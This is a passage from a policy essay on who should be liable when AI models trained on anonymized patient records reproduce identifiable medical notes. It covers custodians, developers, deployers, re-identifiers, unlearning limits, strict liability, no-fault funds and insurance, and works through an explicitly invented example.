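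The CNIL adds that providers should give users a way to report incidents, such as a button in the system, which the woman's colleague might have used. For providers that don't know how to run the tests, the CNIL announced a project called PANAME in 2025 with France's cybersecurity agency, a government unit that analyzes digital platforms, and academic researchers. The project aims to build a shared software library for testing whether AI models reveal personal data. Shared tools would make companies' results comparable, but a regulator would still need the training data to trace a particular leak.

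Careful records can also protect the organization that keeps them. According to the ICO's *What accountability and governance measures do we need?*, the regulator is less likely to take enforcement action against an organization that made a serious effort to comply and had a genuine reason to believe the data were not personal.

### Keeping the evidence or deleting it

Privacy rules lead organizations to destroy records that an auditor would need. The ICO tells them to erase or anonymize personal data once it has served its purpose, and recommends that recipients of shared data destroy or return it when the project ends. An organization that wants to call its own data anonymous cannot keep the original records that would identify people. A company that follows this advice deletes the hospital file after training. If a patient complains two years later, nobody can check the model's output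 against the training data, and the company has nothing to hand over.

Keeping every corpus forever would be worse, since each copy could be stolen or misused. The GDPR lets organizations refuse to erase data they need for legal claims. That is a good reason to preserve a corpus once someone complains, but a poor one for storing every corpus in case someone does.

The hospital group is the natural keeper of the cleaned corpus because it already holds the patients' full records and the key, so storing the file it sent adds little risk. The company could return the corpus after training, delete its own copy and keep only the fingerprint and the logs. An auditor would then run the comparison inside the hospital's systems. However, the hospital group may itself be at fault, and it might prefer that nobody find out how many identifiers it left in. The company's fingerprint guards against that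 too, because the group could not alter the corpus unnoticed.

Query logs are harder to keep because they contain what users typed, including the man's description of his colleague, so a deployer has good privacy reasons to delete them quickly. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days and the woman hears about the note after six months, no one can establish whether the man asked for a sample or went looking for her.

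## Who should bear the liability?

Existing rules don't settle who ought to pay in the invented case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that no jurisdiction has deliberately decided who is liable for failures at each stage of an AI system. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 Colorado law that comes close, dividing fault between developers and deployers, but only in discrimination cases. For a leaked medical record, the custodian, the developer, the deployer or the person who identifies the patient could pay, alone or together, or a fund could pay instead.

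### The custodian

In *Broken Promises of Privacy*, Ohm (2010) argued that lawmakers had used anonymization to avoid weighing privacy against the benefits of sharing data. He wanted them to focus less on which fields a file contains and more on who holds it, how much data they hold and whether the recipients deserve trust. Under his proposal, organizations with enough data to link many facts about a person would owe that person a heightened duty of care. His examples were credit agencies, data brokers and search engines, but a hospital group with years of detailed records is in a similar position.

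Ohm proposed regulation rather than compensation. He wanted regulators to act early because nobody can undo a public link between a record and a name. In 2016, two other law professors, Ira Rubinstein and Woodrow Hartzog, came closer to a rule about fault. They argued that whoever releases a data set should be responsible for protecting the people in it, by removing identifiers carefully and limiting access or use. Their model was data security law, under which a company is at fault if it skips precautions its industry recognizes, even if nobody breaks in. They thought it hopeless to wait for injuries and then divide the blame, because re-identification usually stays hidden and may draw on several data sets.

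*Health Care AI and the Governance of De-identified and Anonymized Data* (Henderson, 2025) proposes a set of duties for Canada. Before sharing de-identified records, an organization would have to assess how sensitive they are, how many there are, who the recipient's partners are and how good the recipient's security is, and keep the assessment for the privacy regulator. Anyone who confidentially shared highly sensitive anonymized data would have to keep a list of recipients. Henderson wrote with Bill C-27 in mind, a federal bill that lapsed in January 2025.

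It is fair to hold a custodian such as a hospital liable when the detail in its file caused the harm. The custodian chose to include that detail, is easy to find, and can protect patients from every model later trained on the file by deleting the detail once. But it can't see what a model has retained. Rubinstein and Hartzog were writing about released data sets. The developer is the party that releases a model, so by their reasoning most of the responsibility for a leak from a model should move to the developer.

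### The developer and the deployer

Only the developer can search the final training corpus for near-copies, reduce the number of training passes, test the outputs and choose the form of release. Some scholars would make developers pay without proof of carelessness. *Acting with AI* (2026) cites David Vladeck, who thinks strict liability (liability without fault) may be the only stable rule for advanced AI, and Morgan, who would focus on defects in the system. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites Sharkey, who relies on product liability, and Gordon-Tapiero and her co-authors, who also rely on unjust enrichment (taking away profits made unfairly at others' expense).

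Most of this scholarship is about what AI systems do rather than what they leak. Unjust enrichment is still attractive for leaks because a court would look at what the company earned from the model, even if each patient lost little. American patients would still need standing to sue, and in *Dinerstein* the district court refused to treat Google's gain as the patient's loss.

Copyright law offers a closer precedent. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) discusses *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which the court made the developer responsible for acquiring its training books lawfully and held that buying a copy later would not excuse the earlier theft. By analogy, anonymizing the records later would not excuse a company that had trained on identifiable ones. The analogy is weaker if a hospital supplied the records and assured the company that they were anonymous.

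That assurance explains why the company did not know who the woman was, but not why it failed to check whether its model copied training notes, which it could have done without knowing any names.

The case for holding the deployer liable is that it controls who can query the model. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant argues that responsibility for privacy leaks should depend on "control over exposure" and the relationship with the people concerned. The participant puts the deployer first on both counts because it chooses the vendor and the terms and deals directly with users.

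This works well for a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own patients' notes, but badly for a clinic that buys the invented note generator, because the people at risk are another hospital's patients. The clinic can require a login and keep logs, and should be liable if it doesn't, but it can't test for copies of notes it doesn't have.

### The person who makes the identification

Jane Yakowitz, a law professor who thinks critics exaggerate the risk of re-identification, would let custodians share anonymized data more freely and punish anyone who abuses it. The crime she proposes requires the offender to reveal both a person's identity and a private fact to someone else. Robert Gellman, a privacy consultant, proposed making deliberate re-identification a felony, with possible prison time for people who do it for profit or out of malice.

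Morally, the person who deliberately reidentifies someone is the easiest to hold liable, since a man who hunts for his colleague's diagnosis has done something worse than a company that tested badly. Ohm objects that a ban on reidentification is hard to enforce, because the only sign that a marketing firm had broken its promise might be slightly better profits. He suggests that heavier penalties, a right for victims to sue and mandatory audit trails might help a little, and that a ban would work better for data shared with a few known recipients than for data released to the public.

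People who re-identify patients can't compensate them if nobody finds out who they are, and most of those who are found couldn't pay for a large leak. The person who triggers a leak may not even be a wrongdoer. In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) point out that a security researcher, a criminal and an ordinary user can all set off the same leak, and that the legal consequences differ depending on what they intended and could foresee. People who deliberately search for patients' identities should be liable, but patients need somebody else to be liable as well.

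### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Economists who study accident law would put liability on the party that can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* takes this rule from Steven Shavell's 1987 work and adds that, if several parties can each reduce the risk, a rule under which one of them bears none of the loss encourages that party to do too little.

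The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a leak from the company's model would do 50 million euros of harm, or 250 euros for each patient in the file, and the chance of a leak is 2 percent if nobody takes extra care. The expected harm is 1 million euros. The company can spend 0.4 million to remove near-copies, train for fewer passes and test with realistic prompts, which cuts the chance to 0.5 percent and saves 0.75 million in expected harm. The hospital group can make the file less detailed at a cost of 1 million, mostly in lost research value, which cuts the chance to 1.2 percent and saves 0.4 million. On these figures, only the company should take its precautions.

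Who should bear the liability depends on the assumptions. The table shows the cost of precautions plus the expected harm that remains, in millions of euros. The hospital group's precaution is assumed to remove two-fifths of the risk left after any precautions the company takes.

| Assumption | Nobody acts | Only the developer acts | Only the custodian acts | Both act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1.00 | **0.65** | 1.60 | 1.55 |
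| The custodian's precaution costs only 0.05 million | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.65 | **0.60** |
| Thirty developers train models on the same file | 30.0 | 19.5 | 19.0 | **17.5** |
| A leak does 20 million of harm, not 50 million | **0.40** | 0.50 | 1.24 | 1.46 |

The second row fits a project that did not need the month of admission, so the hospital group could remove the month at almost no cost. In the third row, the hospital group pays once to protect patients from thirty models, while each developer has to pay for its own tests. UK Biobank, with its thousands of projects, is closer to the third row than to the first.

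In the last row, no precaution is worth its cost, which is a problem for relying on compensation to make companies careful. Suppose the true harm is 50 million euros, but the company expects to pay only 20 million, based on awards of 100 euros a patient. Spending 0.4 million on tests would reduce its expected compensation by only 0.3 million, so it would skip them.

Taken literally, the method can even make the patient liable. The woman could have kept quiet about her illness online at no financial cost, and her colleague might then not have recognized her. But she had no reason to expect that a model would reproduce her discharge summary, and patients gain a lot from talking to one another about their illnesses. The method is useful for assigning liability among organizations that handle records for their own purposes, and it should be used only for them.

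Nobody knows the real probabilities because there are no confirmed cases. The calculation still shows which facts matter most: how much research value the custodian would lose by removing detail, how many models will use the file, and how large the awards would be.

### What a developer can't take back

A developer that finds a leak after release can filter the outputs, try to remove the memorized text from the model, or withdraw the model. How well these measures work depends on whether the developer kept the model on its own servers or published the weights.

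A filter can compare each output with the training notes and block long matches. Tonekaboni and colleagues regard such filters only as a supplement to other protections. A user could ask for a paraphrase, which would reveal the psychiatric stay without matching the notes word for word. The filter also needs a copy of the notes, which thieves could steal.

Machine unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain records. This is difficult, KC and colleagues explain, because a model does not necessarily store a patient's details as a separate record that someone can find and delete. Further training can overwrite memorized text, as it did in the *Hubble* experiments, but deliberately unlearning particular facts has proved less reliable.

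Two experiments from 2024 show how removed material can return. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger applied unlearning methods to language models, then fine-tuned the models on some of the supposedly removed facts. Accuracy on the other removed facts, which nobody could guess from the first group, recovered to 88 percent of its original level, so the methods had mostly hidden the information rather than erased it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues rounded the parameters of unlearned models to fewer digits, as people often do to run a model on a small computer. With unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful, the models retained 21 percent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83 percent after.

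Retraining without the records is the dependable method, but the developer has to find every version of them. In Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues' retraining test, passages survived because partial copies remained in the data. The invented company would only have to repeat its fine-tuning, while a company whose base model was trained on the records would pay much more.

None of this helps once people have downloaded the weights, because they can skip the filter and keep using the old version after the developer publishes a repaired one.

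Whoever publishes the weights should therefore bear more of the liability. Suppose that publication doubles the untreated risk in the invented example to 4 percent, because nobody can limit or log the queries. The company's tests would still remove three-quarters of that risk, leaving an expected harm of 0.5 million euros instead of 0.25 million. The extra 0.25 million results from the choice to publish. No deployer can reduce it by adding a login to its own copy, and patients bear it if the publisher doesn't.

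There are good arguments for limiting a publisher's liability, but not for exempting it. Outsiders can test published models properly, as Li and colleagues did with Me-LLaMA, while a company can hide the faults of a model that stays on its servers. Many publishers are universities that earn nothing from their models. People who fine-tune a model may also cause a leak that the original would not have produced. A publisher should therefore be liable for the records it trained on, but not for records that others add. A university that can't bear this risk can offer a medical model to approved hospitals under contract instead of to everyone.

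### When the anonymization was good enough at the time

Suppose the company spent the 0.4 million, used the best attacks available and found nothing. Two years later, someone publishes a better attack, and it exposes a patient's note. The patient gets nothing under a fault rule, because nobody was careless, but strict liability would still require the company to pay.

Strict liability also affects whether the company releases the model at all. If the model earns 0.5 million euros, a careful company under a fault rule makes 0.1 million after paying for its tests and releases the model, leaving patients with an expected loss of 0.25 million. Under strict liability the company would have to cover that loss, so it would lose 0.15 million and wouldn't release the model. That is the right result if the model is worth only 0.5 million. But if it also saves hospitals 2 million euros' worth of doctors'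 time that the company can't charge for, strict liability would prevent the release of a model that benefits almost everyone.

A state-of-the-art defense offers a middle course by excusing a party that could not have discovered the danger with the knowledge available at the time. The defense needs a demanding standard, because otherwise companies could justify bad practices by showing that other companies follow them too. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a suitable standard from English negligence law, under which professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of colleagues accepts, as long as the practice stands up to "logical scrutiny". Testing a note generator only with general questions would fail this standard, however common the practice was, because published work shows that models copy more when prompts resemble their training data.

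The defense should also depend on results, not on which technique the developer used. Yew and colleagues discuss federated learning, in which each participant trains on its own data and shares only the changes to the model. They warn that the legal duties of holding data may then fall on nobody, or on the users themselves. A developer could use such a method to satisfy a checklist and still release a model that reproduces discharge notes.

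A defense based on anonymizing data once is too generous for the period after release. Bloomberg Law's *AI Identification Means Anonymization Isn’t a Safe Legal Harbor* (2026), written by a lawyer at the firm Goodwin, treats anonymization as a temporary technical condition that weakens as AI improves. Some US rules already cover anonymized data, including the Justice Department's 2025 data security program, which generally does so once the amounts are large enough. If anonymity can fail over time, organizations that rely on it should have to keep checking that it holds.

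Retesting a hosted model can be cheap. Suppose a retest costs 50,000 euros a year, and a new attack would raise the chance of a leak from 0.5 percent back to 2 percent, adding 750,000 euros in expected harm. For a company that would repair or withdraw a model that failed, the retest is worth paying for if such an attack has more than about a 7 percent chance of appearing in a given year. Lermen and colleagues' identification experiments and Knolle and colleagues' work on medical models both appeared in 2026, so the chance seems likely to be at least that high.

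Tonekaboni and colleagues also want testing to continue after release, but they note that no clear criteria yet exist for when a leak requires corrective action. One possible trigger would be that the model, given an ordinary prompt, produces text with a longer match to a training note than to any note written after the company received the file. The company would then have to stop the leak and tell the hospital group, which knows the patients' names and can warn them.

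This duty would treat custodians more fairly than strict liability would. A hospital can't make a released file safer, but it can stop sending it, tell past recipients what has changed and ask them to delete their copies. It should be liable only if it does none of this after learning of the danger. Once weights are published, retesting can only lead to a warning, which is another reason to settle the publisher's liability in advance.

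A patient can still go uncompensated. If someone extracts her note from the model on the day a new attack is discovered, nobody has yet missed a retest or ignored a warning. A state-of-the-art defense would leave her to bear the loss unless there is a way to compensate her that doesn't depend on fault.

### Paying the patient first

Sometimes a patient can't show which step failed because no single step did. KC and colleagues, who work at an audit company, call this compositional harm. Each step is lawful by itself, so someone who reviewed only one company's step would find nothing wrong. But every step is necessary for the harm, and together the steps carry information into a setting that violates the expectations under which the person shared it. KC and colleagues give the example of a person who tells a friend a secret. The friend mentions it at a dinner, and a guest repeats it to the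 person's employer.

Joint liability, which EU data protection law already imposes on parties involved in the same processing, means the patient does not have to work out how much each party contributed to the harm. The alternative is proportionate liability, under which each party pays only its own share.

The choice matters more for AI than for most accidents, because people are inclined to blame the machine. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, one of which involved a leaked manuscript. At first the jurors could divide the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, and 36 percent blamed the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 percent of the instances where a juror had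 blamed the AI, depending on the measure.

Suppose an American jury values the woman's loss at $100,000. It assigns 50 percent of the fault to the company, 20 percent to the hospital group, 25 percent to the man and 5 percent to the woman because she posted about her illness. Under proportionate liability, she can collect $70,000 if the man has no money. Under joint liability, she can collect $95,000 from the company alone. In the few states where any fault by the victim bars a claim, she gets nothing. Each percentage point of fault shifted from the company or the hospital group to the man or the woman can reduce what she collects, although neither of them trained the model.

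Joint liability can be hard on a party with a small share of the fault. If the company goes bankrupt, the hospital group pays $95,000 for 20 percent of the fault and has nobody to recover from. To limit this, some states hold a defendant liable for the whole loss only if it bears at least 51 percent of the fault. The company falls one point short, so the woman would again recover only $70,000. Under such a threshold, her recovery can depend heavily on a percentage that jurors more or less guess.

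Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrower rule that would impose joint liability on those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Their mock jurors rarely moved their verdicts across a legal threshold after learning how that would change the payout, which suggests that real juries would not undermine the rule. This evidence is modest because the participants decided alone and online, without a trial. Still, the rule gives a sensible result in the invented case. The company would be liable for the whole loss because it put an inadequately tested model on a public page, while the hospital group would pay only for its own fault.

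The man could be liable for the whole loss only if he used the page carelessly or worse, and a company should not be able to escape liability by blaming him. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that a developer who blames a user for bypassing its safeguards would have to prove who the user was, that he bypassed them, and perhaps that they were adequate. If the same rule applied to leaks, the careless organization would bear an unknown re-identifier's share of the loss, rather than the patient.

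*Acting with AI* concedes that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence is truly unavailable, but adds that missing evidence is "not neutral" when the developer or deployer controlled the logs. A court could presume that the output came from the woman's record if the company kept neither the training corpus nor its fingerprint. But it should not presume anything from the deletion of query logs on a published schedule, since other users' privacy depends on that deletion.

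### A fund or compulsory insurance

A no-fault fund would pay any patient who could show that a released model had revealed her record, whether or not anyone had been careless. The United States has compensated people injured by vaccines in roughly this way since 1988, with money from a small tax on each dose. No country is known to run such a fund for leaks from AI models.

The sum need not be large. In the invented example, the expected harm from an untested model is 1 million euros, or 5 euros for each of the 200,000 records. Testing reduces it to 1.25 euros a record. If every developer paid the same levy, none would save money by testing. Insurance premiums that reflect risk would give them a reason to test. A company that lowered its premium from 5 euros to 1.25 euros a record would save 750,000 euros, more than the 400,000 euros that testing costs. The insurer would also have a reason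 to check the tests, because it would have to pay for the harm if they were poor.

Insurers would find the risk hard to price, though, because they have no past claims to learn from and a single new attack could expose hundreds of models in the same week. In that case, premiums from the unaffected models would not cover the losses. A workable scheme might combine compulsory insurance up to a fixed amount with a public fund above it. The fund could recover its payments from anyone who had been careless, so developers would still have a reason to test models before publishing them. It would also compensate patients identified by a previously unknown attack.

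### Contracts, research and people who report failures

When a legislature makes one company liable, that company can shift the cost to another by contract. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues treat the developer and the deployer as one defendant, expecting them to settle the division between themselves. Bloomberg Law reports that legal departments increasingly negotiate clauses on re-identification risk, audit rights, further model training and liability.

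This works when both sides have equal bargaining power. But a small hospital that needs a large vendor's software may have to promise to cover the vendor's losses from any leak. In the invented example, that promise would remove the company's reason to spend 0.4 million on tests, which the hospital could not run itself. A large hospital group can also make a start-up with no money accept all the liability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that contracts divide losses between the companies but do not determine their liability to the person harmed.

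A developer should not be able to use a contract to transfer the cost of its own failure to test, and anyone who accepts liability for a leak should have to show insurance for it. Henderson adds that legislators should set high minimum penalties for breaking data-sharing agreements and consider letting the government enforce them on behalf of the party that shared the data. Government enforcement would help a custodian that can't afford to sue its supplier.

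The most serious objection to imposing liability is that hospitals will stop sharing records. Yakowitz mainly criticized Ohm for overlooking the value of widely available data, and Ohm himself cites a survey of American epidemiologists that supports her concern. Two-thirds said the HIPAA privacy rule had made research substantially harder, while only a quarter thought it had improved privacy. A badly designed liability rule could also hinder research while doing little for privacy.

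The law should attach the heaviest liability to public release and leave research in controlled settings alone as far as possible. Ohm proposed something similar for health data in 2010. Researchers whom the law recognized as trustworthy would receive fuller records than HIPAA's de-identified files, under stricter controls and with penalties for abuse. With liability concentrated on release, a scientist who trains a model in a secure data environment and publishes only what she learned would run little risk. The burden would fall on people who want to publish a model trained on patients' notes. Some useful models would stay in the secure environment, but their developers could still earn a wider release by showing that the models don't leak training data.

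Liability rules also have to protect the people who find leaks. Rubinstein and Hartzog thought any ban on re-identification would need robust exemptions for security research, and Yakowitz's proposed crime would not cover a researcher who told only the data's publisher about a re-identification. UK law already has a defense for testers, but contracts can be stricter than criminal law. A hospital that forbids every attempt at re-identification also forbids the tests that would show whether its file is safe. Data-sharing agreements should permit such tests, provided the tester reports the result to the custodian and doesn't publish patients' names.

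A continuing duty to act on known leaks would make some companies prefer not to know about them, because a developer that learns of a leak must repair the model or withdraw it. Legislators could remove the advantage of not knowing by denying the state-of-the-art defense to any developer that has not tested its model, has no address for reports or threatens the people who send them. Once a researcher emailed a report, the developer would be liable for every later leak that it could have stopped.
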